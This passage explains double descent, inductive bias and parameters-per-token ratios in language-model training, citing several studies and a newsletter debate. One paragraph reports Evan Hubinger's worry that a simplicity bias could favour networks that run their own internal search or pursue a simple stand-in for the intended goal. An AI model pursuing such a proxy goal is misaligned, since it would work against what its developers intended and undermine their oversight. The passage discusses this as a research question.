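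Baron and colleagues found averaging useful in the same way. Under an earlier recipe with fixed settings, the best achievable loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as computation increased. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate to the scale and used extra computation for more models, the loss kept falling and went below 3.20.

### Are larger models simpler?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew a broader conclusion from *Deep Double Descent*. At the threshold, perhaps only one realistic setting of the weights fits the training data. Past it, many do, and the result depends on which of them the training procedure tends to find, a tendency called its inductive bias. Since larger networks do better past the threshold, Hubinger argued that this bias must favour good solutions, and probably simple ones. In his view, a larger network that fits the data exactly is in effect simpler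 than a smaller one that does so, and inductive biases will still matter as models grow.

Hubinger was concerned that such a bias towards simplicity might favour networks that carry out a search of their own, because a program that searches for ways to reach a goal can be compact. It might also favour a simple stand-in for the goal the developers intended.

The linear theory supports the first part of this argument, since past the threshold only the prior determines the coefficients along directions without data. But if the bias is a ridge penalty, it can also matter at the threshold.

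The argument that larger models are simpler, and therefore better, is weaker. If a small norm counts as simple, the fit with isotropic features keeps getting simpler even after its test risk starts to rise again, because it has learned less. With random features, the widest model is the best. Whether the largest model is best depends on how well the inductive bias suits the target. Also, the worry about compact search procedures concerns short programs, and a small norm is not the same as a short program.

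In the newsletter, Shah accepted that double descent exists but doubted that the experiments represented ordinary practice, because they added label noise and practitioners usually train wider ResNets. Later results on clean data, and the absence of the peak from most scaling studies, support this doubt.

Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized" because there is so much training data, and pointed out that even the largest version of the language model GPT-2 had not fully fitted its training text. If so, behavior past the threshold would matter little for such systems.

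By a simple count, practice has confirmed this. Kim and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of 20 training tokens per parameter, and note that developers who want cheap, small models use up to 2,000. If each token counts as an example, γ is between 0.0005 and 0.05, far below 1. At these ratios, an isotropic linear model with no penalty has almost no excess variance, and the choice of prior hardly affects it.

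That may not last. According to Kim and colleagues, the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows 3% a year. Baron and colleagues cite a forecast that language models' training sets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Developers who run out of new text can repeat what they have or enlarge their models, and both bring a model closer to fitting its training data exactly. So far, though, the evidence on models with several parameters per token comes from small research models, not the largest commercial ones.

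The number of parameters per token also changes when developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Kim and colleagues did this with a model of about 3 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, or about 0.75 parameters per token. Repeating the data and averaging several models both improved accuracy, but weight decay did not help. Under the linear account, a possible reason is that the model starts from useful weights, and weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards their starting values.
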